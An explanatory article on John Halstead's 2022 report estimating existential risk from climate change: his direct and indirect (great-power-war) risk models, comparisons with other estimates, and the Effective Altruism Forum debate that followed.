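# John Halstead's "Climate Change and Longtermism" report and its estimate of existential risk from climate change

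## How the report came about and what it asks

John Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022) is a report of more than 400 pages on how far climate change threatens humanity's long-term future. It covers greenhouse gas emissions, warming, harvests, heat, sea level, economics, migration and war. Its two main results are estimates of direct and indirect risk. Halstead built several models of the chance that the physical effects of warming drive humanity extinct, and he struggled to get an answer above 1 in 100,000, counting all future time. His best guess for the chance that warming indirectly causes an existential catastrophe, mainly through war between major powers, is also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get that estimate above 1 in 1,000.

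An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Direct risk is the chance that the physical effects of warming, such as heat or crop failure, cause extinction or collapse by themselves. Indirect risk is the chance that warming leads to catastrophe by making something else more likely or worse. The two figures are less comparable than they seem, because the direct figure is roughly the highest Halstead could get from his models and covers only extinction, while the indirect figure is a central guess with an upper bound a hundred times higher. In his summary, Halstead gives no number for a direct collapse of civilisation and says only that one proposed route, the failure of ecosystems and then of farming, carries minimal risk. Neither figure measures suffering, so a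 disaster could kill hundreds of millions of people without counting towards either, as long as humanity survived and eventually recovered.

Halstead uses this bar because he is a longtermist, meaning he thinks that influencing the long-term future, thousands of years ahead and beyond, is a key moral priority. He argues that future lives matter as much as present ones, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that what people do now may predictably change how those lives go.

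Economists face the same issue when they choose a rate of pure time preference, which is how much they discount people's welfare each year merely because it lies in the future. A longtermist sets it at zero. William Nordhaus, whose DICE model is a standard tool of climate economics, set it at 1% a year in 2008. Halstead points out that at that rate, one death today outweighs 100 deaths 500 years from now (compounding 1% over 500 years gives a factor of about 145). The usual defence is that people show impatience in how they save and spend. Halstead answers that impatience about one's own welfare has no bearing on how much other people's welfare should count. Economists also discount because they expect later generations to be richer. Halstead doubts this for many low-latitude countries, where climate damage will be worst and incomes have often barely grown.

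Climate change suits this kind of analysis because carbon dioxide concentrations take hundreds of thousands of years to return to natural levels unless people remove the gas. Halstead's most likely figure for sea level rise on current policy is 75 centimetres this century and 10 metres over 10,000 years. He most wants to avoid outcomes that are significant as well as persistent, such as extinction, societal collapse, a permanent turn for the worse in human values and prolonged economic stagnation.

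### Halstead's climate work before 2022

Halstead had worked on climate change for years before the report, and had become less worried about it over that time. He later said that in 2016 he was much more worried about it than the average researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risks. He attributed this change to reading the research on climate impacts and to the improving outlook for emissions.

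In March 2018, Halstead published *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, a journal article about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The article put the "arguable environmental existential risks" of climate change at between under 1% and 3.5%. He presented it in a post titled *Climate change, geoengineering and existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their resources. He called the article the most comprehensive discussion he knew of on the scale of existential risk from climate change. "Arguable" is vague and the range is not a best guess, but its upper end is 3,500 times the 2022 report's estimate of direct risk.

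In the same year he wrote a guide for donors at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs who have promised part of their wealth to charity. *Climate change* (Halstead, 2018) described an unprecedented problem on which global efforts had so far failed, and discussed what philanthropists could do about it. Before publishing his low estimate of the risk in 2022, Halstead also helped to set up the Founders Pledge Climate Change Fund. The fund seems to have started around late 2020, since Founders Pledge's *Climate News & Research* lists a piece from November 2022 called "The Climate Change Fund at Two". It pools donations for work on carbon emissions, air pollution and energy poverty, according to EA Funds' *Founders Pledge (Climate Change Fund)*, and Halstead says it has helped to move millions of dollars to climate charities.

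By late 2021 Halstead was arguing in public that the worst outcomes had become much less likely. He wrote *Good news on climate change*, a Forum post, with Johannes Ackva, who leads climate research at Founders Pledge. They revisited a 2015 estimate by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who gave an 11% chance of more than 6°C of warming on current policy. Halstead and Ackva put that chance well below 1%, because emissions looked likely to be lower and a very strong climate response to carbon dioxide had become less plausible. They defined a global catastrophe as one that kills over a tenth of the world's people or does equivalent damage, and reasoned that if this takes more than 6°C of warming, the risk had fallen at least tenfold. They claimed only that the risk had fallen, and disagreed "a fair amount" about its absolute level. The post covered only current policy up to 2100.

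He also changed his mind about climate-economy models, which convert a given amount of warming into lost economic output. He used to be critical of them because their estimates depended heavily on what each modeller assumed about warming above 4.4°C, where there was little research. He found the results "unmotivated and arbitrary". He now puts the chance of such warming below 1% given likely trends in policy, and there is plenty of research on warming up to that level. So he trusts the recent models that add up damage sector by sector, though he grants that they leave out conflict and tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or in a way that is hard to reverse). His old criticism would still apply if the world warmed by 5°C or 6°C.

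### A report for *What We Owe the Future*

Halstead wrote the 2022 report for the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, as research for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which makes the case for longtermism. Halstead began work on it in 2021. He states that the views are his own, and the report is not a Founders Pledge publication, although Ackva is among the nineteen reviewers he thanks. The book's website hosts the report as part of its supplementary materials, which also include studies of how violent people were before agriculture and how many lives the future might hold, and 22 questions on long-term climate risk that a team of proven forecasters analysed.

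Halstead announced the report in August 2022 in a Forum post, *Climate Change & Longtermism*. One commenter had come to worry less about climate change partly because Halstead and Ackva had come to think the risk was lower, but admitted to not having looked into their reasoning.

The best-known earlier estimate was a hundred times higher than Halstead's. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on the main threats to humanity's future, that climate change had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. A later Forum discussion, *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming*, gives the period as 2021 to 2120. Ord reached the number by judgement rather than from a model, but he has since explained where much of it came from.

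In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord points to climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms when the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. When he wrote *The Precipice*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, held that the value was likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, where "likely" meant a two-thirds chance. If the remaining third is split evenly, there is about a 1 in 6 chance that the true value is above 4.5°C, possibly well above. Much of the existential risk came from that possibility, and very high emissions would have made it worse. Both dangers have since shrunk. The IPCC's likely range is now 2.5°C to 4°C, with a 95% chance that the value is under 5°C, and Ord sees emissions heading between the lower two of the four standard pathways. He concludes that the existential risk has fallen but doesn't give a new estimate.

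Newer evidence explains part of the gap between Ord's and Halstead's estimates, though probably not all of it. If the tenfold fall in *Good news on climate change* is a rough guide, Ord's 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 10,000, which is still ten times Halstead's direct figure. Much of the rest is presumably disagreement about what extreme warming would do to people. They also estimated different things, since Ord's figure covers any existential catastrophe within a century, while Halstead's direct figure covers extinction over all time. Halstead thinks Ord's estimate is too high, but his own upper limit for the indirect risk is also 1 in 1,000.

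### Where the next dollar does most good

Halstead wanted to help people who aim to do the most good decide what to do with their time and money now, given how everyone else is already spending theirs. Economists call this a question about the margin, because it concerns the effect of one more dollar or one more worker. The answer can be quite different from the answer to how much the world should spend on climate change in total, which Halstead did not set out to decide. For example, if a problem deserves a trillion dollars a year and already gets it, another donation may achieve little there, while a problem that hardly anyone works on may still have cheap and obvious steps left to take.

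Halstead thinks engineered viruses, advanced AI and nuclear war are more pressing than climate change on the margin. He still calls climate change one of the most important problems in the world and would like governments and companies to spend more on it, but he wants the other risks to get comparable attention. He also thinks this ranking does not depend on longtermism, because the other risks are large enough within this century that people who care only about those alive today should agree with it.

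To show how large, he cited forecasts available in 2022. On Metaculus, a site that pools forecasters' predictions, the expected date for AI better than humans at all relevant tasks was 2042. A model by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave a date of 2040. A 2017 survey of AI researchers implied about a 4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Metaculus forecasts also implied a 7% chance that synthetic biology would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100, a 0.7% chance that it would kill more than 95%, and an 8% chance of thermonuclear war by 2070. Since then, expected dates for human-level AI have moved earlier. Ord judges that nuclear risk has risen and that language models are making engineered pandemics easier to attempt.

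Even the 0.7% is 700 times Halstead's best guess for indirect climate risk, although killing 95% of people is not quite the same as an existential catastrophe. Some people who accept that the direct risk is low reply that indirect effects could make climate change as large a risk as the others. Halstead responds that the other risks also have indirect effects, and that larger direct risks should generally bring larger indirect ones.

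The rest of his case is about neglectedness, meaning how little work goes into a problem. He asks readers to imagine climate change with only the support that the other risks get. A few hundred people would think it important, instead of at least tens of millions. Philanthropists would spend a few million dollars a year on it, down from $10 billion, and society as a whole would spend a million, down from $1 trillion. (These imagined figures are inconsistent, since society as a whole cannot spend less than its philanthropists.) The international bodies in charge would not exist, or would have the budget of a McDonald's restaurant. He writes that the situation for the other risks is this bad "and then some". In their 2021 post, he and Ackva had argued that trillions of dollars of spending on climate change were starting to work, and that a similar effort on pandemics would greatly reduce that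 risk too.

A reader on the Forum objected that the passage overstated the contrast. Surveys find that substantial shares of the public and of experts consider nuclear weapons, bioweapons and AI important problems. Governments devote very large resources to preventing nuclear proliferation, and biodefence has received billions of dollars, even if much of that money was poorly aimed at catastrophic risks. The Biological Weapons Convention's tiny budget is due in large part to political deadlock, so it is a poor measure of the money available. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, two funders with priorities close to Halstead's, were by then spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on catastrophic risks. Halstead replied that these were good points and that he would amend the passage, but the copy of the report on the book's website still has the original wording.

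The objection makes the contrast smaller, but hundreds of millions of dollars is still far less than $10 billion, and the same reader still called the underinvestment absurd. Some of that money is also no longer available. The Future Fund closed in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had financed it, collapsed. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation, once the source of about 45% of funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, has left the field. Halstead was wrong, though, that governments spend almost nothing on these risks, at least for nuclear weapons and biodefence. If those risks are less neglected than he wrote, his ranking depends more on the size of each risk, and therefore on whether 1 in 100,000 is roughly right for climate change.

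## War and other indirect routes to catastrophe

In the Forum comments on *Climate change and longtermism*, a reader asked Halstead to justify treating war between major powers as the main indirect danger. Halstead replied that it was the most obvious indirect effect that could change the overall risk, and asked what effect the reader thought was more important.

In the route Halstead finds most plausible, farm losses lead to civil conflict, which then leads to war between states. Most of the research concerns the link between farm losses and civil conflict, because wars between states have become rare since 1945.

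### From farm losses to civil conflict

Researchers usually define civil conflict as fighting between a government and its own citizens that kills more than 25 people. According to Halstead, researchers broadly agree that climate change is most likely to cause such conflict in low- and middle-income countries, mainly by damaging agriculture. They also agree that climate has mattered much less so far than poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of fighting. In a 2019 survey of experts from both sides of the debate, most thought climate accounted for around 10% of civil conflict risk to date.

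Researchers disagree about how much future warming will increase conflict. Some of the highest estimates come from the economists Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel, whose paper *Climate and Conflict* (2015) pooled the existing studies. They found that conflict between groups rises by about 11% for each standard deviation of warming, a unit based on how much temperature normally varies. Halstead expects about eight standard deviations of warming by 2100 if the world warms by 5°C, but he thinks the true effect is under 5% per standard deviation.

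Halstead starts with an earlier study, *Warming Increases the Risk of Civil War in Africa* (2009), in which Burke and colleagues linked hotter years to more civil war between 1981 and 2002. They counted a country as at war only in years with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Sierra Leone's war lasted from 1991 to 2000, but their data include only 1998 and 1999. When other researchers set the threshold at 500 or 2,000 deaths, the effect fell to about zero. It also shrank in most versions of the analysis that included data from after 2004, and it nearly vanished without six conflicts in Guinea-Bissau, Sierra Leone, Chad and Congo, all of which involved foreign intervention. Hsiang and a co-author replied that the margins of error in these reanalyses were wide enough to include the original result. Halstead answers that this test would make whichever paper came out first almost impossible to refute.

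Halstead objects partly to what the 2015 analysis included. It counted riots, coups, gang killings and changes of political institutions as conflict, along with civil war. One of the included studies found that droughts in Africa led to more democratic government, which is not a form of violence. Of the ten studies of temperature and civil conflict, seven covered only Africa, although Asia had nearly half of the world's active civil wars in 2014.

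He also suspects that studies finding no effect tend to go unpublished. If researchers published everything, studies with larger samples should show clearly stronger statistical results, but among the temperature studies this relationship was weak. Burke and colleagues reported this pattern but did not correct for it. Halstead therefore cuts their estimate by more than half. The size of that cut is a judgement based on other fields, such as psychology, where pooled estimates have been nearly three times as large as the results of big preregistered trials. He has no equivalent test for conflict research.

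The economists compare the same place in hotter and cooler years so that lasting differences between countries don't bias their results. Many of their critics adjust for income instead, which hides any effect that climate has by making people poorer. Halstead accepts that the economists' design is better at isolating causes, but thinks they go too far in discarding all other evidence.

Halstead miscalculates future battle deaths in Africa, though the error works against his own case. Battle deaths there have averaged about 5,000 a year since 2000. He writes that they would rise to 40,000 a year by 2100 under the 11% estimate and to around 6,000 under his preferred 5%. Eight increases of 11% add up to 88%, which would bring the annual total to about 9,400, or 11,500 if the increases compound. Eight increases of 5% would bring it to about 7,000. For comparison, road accidents kill more than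 a million people a year worldwide.

### From civil conflict to war between states

There is less research on the second link. Halstead cites some evidence that countries in civil conflict are more likely to get into military disputes with other states, and that large cross-border refugee flows raise the risk of conflict. But a threat or a show of force is enough to count as a military dispute, and few disputes become wars between major powers.

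Refugees helped cause the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, after people fled to India from East Pakistan (now Bangladesh) during fighting between the Pakistani army and Bengali separatists. Halstead doubts that weather would have a similar effect, because most people displaced by weather stay in their own country and move only for a short time. Storms, floods, earthquakes and similar disasters displaced 3.9 million people within India in 2020, and he expects rising seas to add tens of thousands a year.

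Civil wars can draw in major powers, as Syria's did. The United States and Russia armed opposing sides, and American commandos destroyed a force of Russian mercenaries. Even so, the risk of open war between the two countries seemed small. Some scholars think a long drought helped start the war, but others strongly dispute this.

### Which wars climate change could make more likely

Halstead considered the pairs of powers that seem most likely to fight. In August 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of war between the US and Russia before 2050 and a 20% chance of war between India and China before 2035. They gave a 61% chance that fighting between India and Pakistan would kill at least 100 people by 2050.

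Halstead sees almost no role for climate in a war involving Russia or in one between the US and China. The main dispute between the US and China is over Taiwan. He considers two explanations for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, NATO's expansion and Russian nationalism, and climate has little to do with either.

India and Pakistan are the most likely case. They have nuclear weapons, a shared border, a history of war and an unresolved dispute over Kashmir. Around 40% of workers in each country are in farming, and both will suffer badly from heat. 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on doing good through a career, mentions the suggestion that water shortages could raise the risk of conflict in Kashmir, but is unsure whether this is right. Halstead thinks water is a weak cause of war. When he wrote, the commission that manages the Indus river had survived two wars between the countries.

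Estimates of how much warming would reduce incomes depend heavily on the method. Models that add up damage sector by sector put India's loss in 2100 at 4% to 8% of GDP for 2.5°C of warming, and 8% to 15% for 4°C. Burke and colleagues' statistical method, which is based on past weather, gives losses of 50% and 80% at the same levels of warming. Even with an 80% loss, the average Indian would be more than three times as rich as today, because the projections assume so much growth.

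Halstead trusts the first kind of model more, but thinks it could understate the damage at 4°C by a factor of two to four. He argues that even a 40% loss at 4°C would mean an expected loss of only about 2% of GDP, since that much warming has roughly a 5% chance. That figure leaves out the damage in the other 95% of cases. If those cases bring the 4% to 8% loss that the models give for 2.5°C, India's expected loss is about 6% to 10%. This is still small next to the projected growth, and Halstead finds limited evidence that poor economic performance causes wars between states.

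Halstead thinks climate change matters less to the risk of war between India and China. China is richer and should suffer less from warming, so the only plausible route to war he sees is unrest in India.

### The model

Halstead then put these judgements into a spreadsheet. He warned that the result could look more precise than it is, because almost no research exists on many of the inputs. He assumed that all of the risk comes from India's possible wars with Pakistan and China. He also adopted Ord's premise that most existential risk lies in AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies. War would matter mainly by making those dangers worse, for example if rival states rushed to build advanced AI and neglected safety.

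The text of the report gives only some of the inputs, and only for the pessimistic case. For India and Pakistan, the calculation seems to work like this:

1. Climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in the two countries.
2. Civil conflict accounts for 20% of the risk of war between them this century.
3. Conflict between them accounts for 10% of the existential risk that great power war creates through AI, 30% of the risk it creates through biotechnology and 20% of the risk it creates through other human-made dangers.
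4. Great power war creates some total amount of existential risk through each of these, which the text does not state.

The first two inputs multiply to one fifteenth, so climate change is responsible for about 7% of the risk of war between India and Pakistan. Step 4 and the inputs for India and China were presumably in the spreadsheet, but a commenter on *Climate change and longtermism* later found that the spreadsheet had been deleted. The inputs behind the best guess of 1 in 100,000 can't be recovered either, because the text doesn't give them.

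Step 4 can be roughly inferred from Ord's numbers. Halstead lists them as 10 percentage points of existential risk over the next century from AI, 3 from biotechnology, 3 from unforeseen technology and 3 from other human-made causes. If all of this risk came through great power war, India and Pakistan would account for 10% of the AI risk, 30% of the biotechnology risk and 20% of the rest, or 3.1 points in total. One fifteenth of that is about 0.2%, or 1 in 500. The pessimistic figure of 1 in 1,000 would therefore require about half of Ord's risk to come through great power war, or less if India and China add much.

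The best guess is a hundred times lower. Modest changes to the inputs can produce a difference that large because the model multiplies several uncertain numbers together. For example, dividing each of the first three inputs by five would lower the result by a factor of 125.

The pessimistic inputs are also not very extreme. Halstead says that the 2015 estimate by Burke and colleagues, taken at face value, implies that civil conflict risk rises by about 50% at 2°C. If risk rises from 100 to 150, climate accounts for 50 of the 150, which is the one-third share he uses. At 4°C, the same estimate would make climate's share half.

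A bigger problem is that the model includes no effect of climate change on the chance of a war between the US and China. Halstead has good reasons to think the effect is small, but even a small effect can matter when the final estimate is 1 in 100,000. Suppose a tenth of Ord's AI risk came through such a war, and climate change accounted for a thousandth of the chance of that war. This alone would add 1 in 100,000, as much as Halstead's entire best guess.

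### Effects other than war

Halstead also considered whether heat makes individuals more violent. This could matter for the long term if warming made the whole world's population more aggressive. It would matter less if crime rises in warm weather only because people go out and meet more often. Researchers haven't settled which explanation is right. Burke and colleagues found that violence between individuals rises by 2.3% per standard deviation of warming, or about 18% for eight standard deviations. Halstead thinks this is probably too high, and notes that the US homicide rate fell by 40% in the 1990s.

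80,000 Hours adds some routes that are harder to measure, and does not quantify them. Governments could lose tax revenue and become less able to act. Countries might also try to cool the planet artificially and then blame each other for droughts.

### How other estimates compare

*Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022), by the forecasting company Good Judgment, contains the forecasts produced alongside MacAskill's book. The company asked its team whether climate change would be a necessary, though not always sufficient, cause of human extinction. Their combined forecast was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2300, far above any risk estimate in Halstead's report.

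A few forecasters account for most of that. For 2300, 21 of the 26 forecasters gave answers between 0% and 1%, with a median of 0.05%. Four answered between 2% and 5%, and one answered 55%. In a simple average, the 55% answer contributes about 2.1 of the 3 percentage points. Good Judgment combines forecasts by its own method, but the result here is close to a simple average. For 2100, one person answered 10% and almost all the others answered between 0% and 1%, with a median of 0.00055%, or about 1 in 180,000.

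The medians probably better reflect what a typical forecaster thought, but they exclude everyone who answered above 1%, so they are slightly too low for the whole group. People are also bad at telling tiny probabilities apart, and it is hard to know how much thought went into the difference between 0.00055% and 0.005%.

One forecaster showed the working for 2100. This person took each major threat, guessed its chance of causing extinction, and then guessed how often climate change would be a necessary condition:

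| Threat | Chance of extinction by 2100 | Share that needs climate change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| AI | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Natural risks | 0.01% | 30% | 0.003% |
| Unknown risks | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
| **Total** | | | **0.048%** |

The total is about 1 in 2,000. The shares in the third column are guesses, and the total depends on them completely.

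80,000 Hours puts the indirect risk at roughly 1 in 10,000, down from 1 in 1,000 in an earlier version of its profile. In both versions, the organisation started from its estimate of the direct risk and assumed that the indirect risk was at most some multiple of it. It has cut the direct estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. It isn't obvious why a lower direct risk should imply a lower indirect risk, since the chance that heat kills everyone has little bearing on the chance that India and Pakistan go to war.

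Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the profile, also tried a more direct calculation for nuclear war. He thought climate change's share of the responsibility for such a war was probably much less than 10%. A share of 1% would give an indirect risk of less than 1 in 100,000, which seemed a bit small to him.

These estimates cover different outcomes and periods:

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
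| Halstead, best guess | Existential catastrophe through great power war | Apparently this century | 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead, pessimistic | Same | Same | 1 in 1,000 |
| Good Judgment, combined | Extinction with climate as a necessary cause | By 2100 / by 2300 | 1 in 100 / 1 in 33 |
| Good Judgment, median of answers from 0% to 1% | Same | By 2100 / by 2300 | 1 in 180,000 / 1 in 2,000 |
| One Good Judgment forecaster | Same | By 2100 | 1 in 2,000 |
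| 80,000 Hours | Climate's contribution to other existential risks | Not stated | 1 in 10,000 |

Extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, so the extinction estimates should be lower, all else equal. But the forecaster who showed their working got a result 48 times Halstead's best guess, over roughly the same period and despite assuming a much lower risk from AI than Ord did. That forecaster attributed a small share of the risk from every threat to climate change, while Halstead counted a share of the risk from only two possible wars.

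## Criticism and replies since August 2022

The longest argument about the report took place in the comments under Halstead's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter, Gideon Futerman, asked why Halstead had nothing on systemic or cascading risk, the risk from failures that spread through connected systems such as food, finance and politics. Risk researchers often separate a hazard, such as a drought, from exposure (who and what lies in its path) and vulnerability (how badly it hurts them). Futerman asked about these last two as well, because he thought Halstead had looked almost entirely at hazards.

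### The papers Halstead left out

Futerman named three papers he expected to find in the report. Beard and colleagues (2021) argue that climate change adds to catastrophic risk by damaging the systems people depend on, with ecological and social breakdown worsening each other. Richards and colleagues (2021) use published evidence to trace a path from climate change through food shortages to societal collapse. Beard and Kemp call this path "one highly concerning risk cascade" in *Existential Change*. Kemp and colleagues (*Climate Endgame*, 2022) argue that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes, including extinction, and should study them seriously.

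Halstead replied that he had read the papers and answered them directly in earlier drafts. The final version addresses their claims without naming the papers, mostly in the chapter on food. *Climate Endgame* came out two weeks before the report, too late for him to discuss it. He also complained that Beard and colleagues ignore evidence that the world is not about to run out of phosphorus or soil.

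Another commenter asked why Halstead had not cited these papers if he had refuted them. The complaint seems fair, because readers who know the papers have to guess which passages answer them, and other readers won't learn that there is a dispute. The excuse about timing applies to only one of the three papers.

When pressed, Halstead gave specific errors in *Climate Endgame*. Kemp and colleagues cited the IPCC for an 18% chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5°C, which overstates the danger. If the uncertainty is symmetric, the IPCC's likely range implies about a 17% chance of more than 4°C, so the chance of more than 4.5°C should be lower. They also understated the danger when they wrote that faster economic growth could make RCP8.5, a standard pathway with very high emissions, 35% more likely. The study they cited found a greater than 35% chance that concentrations would exceed that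 pathway.

Halstead's main defence was that direct and indirect risk together cover everything. He defined indirect risk as anything that works through people harming each other, such as crime, war or weakened institutions. A critic replied that sorting risks by whether their names have an odd or even number of letters would also cover everything. Halstead accepted the comparison and said that anyone who correctly assessed both the viruses with odd-numbered names and those with even-numbered names would have assessed all viruses.

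Halstead's logic is right, but it helps only if the estimate for each category is complete. He bases his estimate of indirect risk on India's possible wars with Pakistan and China. He also lists weakened institutions as an indirect impact, but they affect the estimate only if they lead to one of those wars.

### Futerman's cascade

Halstead repeatedly asked his critics for a concrete chain of events that he had missed. Futerman eventually wrote one, warning that he had just made it up and that it was probably not the most plausible:

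1. Countries adapt to warming with defences that break easily, and farming becomes concentrated in the regions that cope best.
2. A disaster hits one or more of these critical places. The emergency uses up money, and countries struggle to maintain their defences.
3. Unrest spreads, and a mid-sized economy nearly collapses.
4. An engineered pandemic kills 1% of the world's people during a major drought. Climate change has made this more likely by increasing the number of people who want to kill everyone. A war over water draws in the major powers.
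5. India's government fails to relieve a famine in a Muslim-majority region. A police massacre sets off a rebellion, and the government falls.
6. A major economy defaults on its debts. China cuts off the source of the Brahmaputra river, someone uses a tactical nuclear weapon, and markets collapse. Countries can no longer afford to adapt.

Futerman did not extend the scenario to global collapse or extinction, and said there were thousands of similar scenarios. Halstead did not reply to it in the thread.

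Halstead's analysis already covers some of this, since it describes how unrest in India could lead to a war with China. But his war model omits the second step, in which a shock unrelated to the climate could leave countries unable to pay for the defences that keep climate damage low. However, the pandemic and the nuclear weapon cause much of the damage in this scenario, and climate change is only partly responsible for those.

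The scenario is little help in estimating probability. If each of the six steps had a 1 in 10 chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 1 in a million chance. A thousand separate chains of this kind would add up to about 1 in 1,000, which is Halstead's upper limit for indirect risk. But many of the chains would share steps, so their probabilities can't simply be added, and nobody has estimated how many distinct chains there are. Futerman gives good reason to think that Halstead's model is incomplete, but little indication of how far off its estimate is.

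### Is the world that fragile?

Halstead and Futerman continued the argument in November 2022, after Futerman posted a talk on the Forum about existential risk in complex systems. Halstead objected that if climate damage of a few percent of GDP can set off a cascade that brings down civilisation, so can many other problems of similar economic size. He named eleven, including antimicrobial resistance, bad monetary policy and housing regulation, and concluded that if the cascade argument were right, doom would be almost certain.

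His own numbers don't support that conclusion. He supposed that each problem would add between 0.01 and 1 percentage points of existential risk, so the eleven he named would add at most 11 points, which would be alarming but far from certainty.

He also argued that the world was much poorer in the 1920s and in 1980, and so less able to cope with bad weather, yet no weather disaster set off a global cascade. Deaths from such disasters have fallen enormously since the 1920s. Futerman replied that today's tightly connected economy is only a few decades old. If the chance of a cascade is 5% a century, there is about a 98% chance of seeing none in 40 years. So the historical record is good evidence that society isn't extremely fragile, but it isn't enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

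Futerman also pointed to past societies that collapsed partly because of changes in climate. Halstead replied that these collapses were local and mostly followed cooling. He said the climate usually contributed by causing harvests to fail, when over 90% of people worked in farming, and that this link no longer held by the industrial revolution.

When Halstead asked for a number, Futerman guessed that climate change adds between less than 0.01 and 2 percentage points to existential risk, though he has little confidence in such estimates. The range has no exact lower limit, so it could include Halstead's best guess. Futerman agrees that a climate catastrophe is unlikely, but thinks Halstead has not shown that it is *extremely* unlikely. He thinks that claiming a catastrophe is extremely unlikely requires stronger evidence than claiming that something might contribute to one.

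He also accused Halstead of a double standard, because Halstead accepts speculative forecasts about AI and engineered pandemics but wants a detailed mechanism for climate change. Halstead replied that half an hour of reading about gene synthesis is enough to see how biotechnology could cause a global catastrophe, but that after six years of research on climate change he still struggled to see how it could cause one. His difficulty is some evidence against such a risk, but a risk made up of many small contributions would be hard to picture even if it were real.

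### What the reviewers checked

Halstead named nineteen reviewers, including climate scientists, economists and a conflict researcher. He paid the outside experts, most of whom read the sections closest to their own field. One of them, Joshua Horton, reviewed a section on solar geoengineering that Halstead was still revising for a later version.

Peter Watson, a climate scientist at the University of Bristol, wrote in the comments that he had checked his parts of the report much as he would check a journal article, and thought they captured the physical science well. He couldn't vouch for the rest as an expert and had not really reviewed the methodology. Halstead said that many people had looked at the overall report and were free to point out omissions, but he did not name anyone who had specifically assessed its approach.

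Halstead made the decision to publish, and the reviewers could not block it. He says he accepted the vast majority of their suggested changes. The main disagreement he remembered was with Keith Wiebe of the International Food Policy Research Institute, who disputed some of his claims about extreme warming and agriculture. This disagreement matters because Halstead relies mostly on the food chapter to answer Beard and Richards.

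Futerman asked Halstead to publish the reviewers' comments, as the IPCC does. Halstead agreed to ask the reviewers for permission, although a couple he had already approached had not responded. Futerman later asked for an update and got no answer in the thread. The comments do not appear to have been published.

The report contained some errors. A reader pointed out that Halstead's figure of 1 trillion tonnes of carbon in permafrost covers only the top three metres of soil, while the usual total is about 1.5 trillion. Halstead also agreed to revise his discussion of the moist greenhouse, a very hot, humid climate in which a planet slowly loses its water to space. He still thought Ord's estimate was too high.

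Halstead doubts that ordinary peer review would have done better. His example was a 2018 paper on "Hothouse Earth", which argues that modest warming could trigger feedbacks that keep heating the planet. Researchers have cited it more than 2,000 times, but Halstead thinks it is wrong and says the IPCC also disagrees with it. He seldom departs from the IPCC. One critic claimed that the IPCC tones down its conclusions for political reasons. Watson had seen no strong evidence of this, but he agreed that the IPCC says too little about unlikely outcomes with very large effects. Those outcomes matter most for Halstead's estimates, so agreement with the IPCC is less reassuring than it would be for an estimate of, say, sea level in 2050.

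### Damage after 2100

Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, argued that the economic models Halstead relies on are unsuitable for a longtermist because some discount future welfare and others stop counting damage in 2100. Halstead replied that the model he favours, by Takakura and colleagues (2019), does not discount. Tadepalli answered that stopping in 2100 has the same effect as giving all later damage no weight.

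Halstead said that nobody could build a useful model covering a million years, and that what happens this century may matter most if this is the most influential century in history. Tadepalli suggested running the models for 500 years instead. He also pointed out that this century might be influential only because of AI and engineered pandemics. If climate change affects neither, climate damage before 2100 has no special importance. Halstead could have replied that in his war model, climate change makes those dangers slightly worse.

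A third commenter thought later damage would be easy to handle, because at 3% annual growth the world economy would reach about a quadrillion dollars in 2100, enough to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale. Tadepalli replied that the models already include growth, and that their estimates of the harm from each tonne of carbon dioxide still depend heavily on the discount rate, which suggests much of the harm comes late.

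Tadepalli's objection is more about how bad climate change is than about the chance of extinction, since even centuries of economic losses need not end in an existential catastrophe. But it shows a gap in the indirect estimate, because the war model apparently covers only this century. If the risk through war were the same in each of five centuries, the total would be about five times Halstead's best guess.

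### Recovering from another disaster

Climate change could also make it harder to rebuild after a nuclear war or a pandemic. Halstead accepts that extreme warming would do this, but he thinks the warming that now looks plausible would not be a large barrier. Futerman found no sources for this claim in the section on the subject and asked what it was based on. Halstead pointed to economic models in which 4°C of warming costs about 5% of world GDP.

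The models are weak evidence about life after a collapse because they describe a rich world with working trade and steady growth, which survivors would not have. Halstead made a better argument in his later exchange with Futerman. He said that people already live in places with average temperatures from about 10°C (the UK) to 25°C (South Asia), so survivors would probably be able to farm somewhere. One Forum writer argued in 2023 that extra warming might help with food shortages after a disaster that blocks sunlight, such as a nuclear winter.

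Even a small effect of warming on recovery from a catastrophe would matter at the scale of Halstead's estimates. The forecasts he cites imply a 0.7% chance that synthetic biology kills more than 95% of people by 2100. If warming lowered the chance of recovering from that by 0.15 percentage points, it would add about 1 in 100,000 to existential risk, which is as large as his best guess for all indirect risk. His war model does not include this effect.

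### Later attacks and uses

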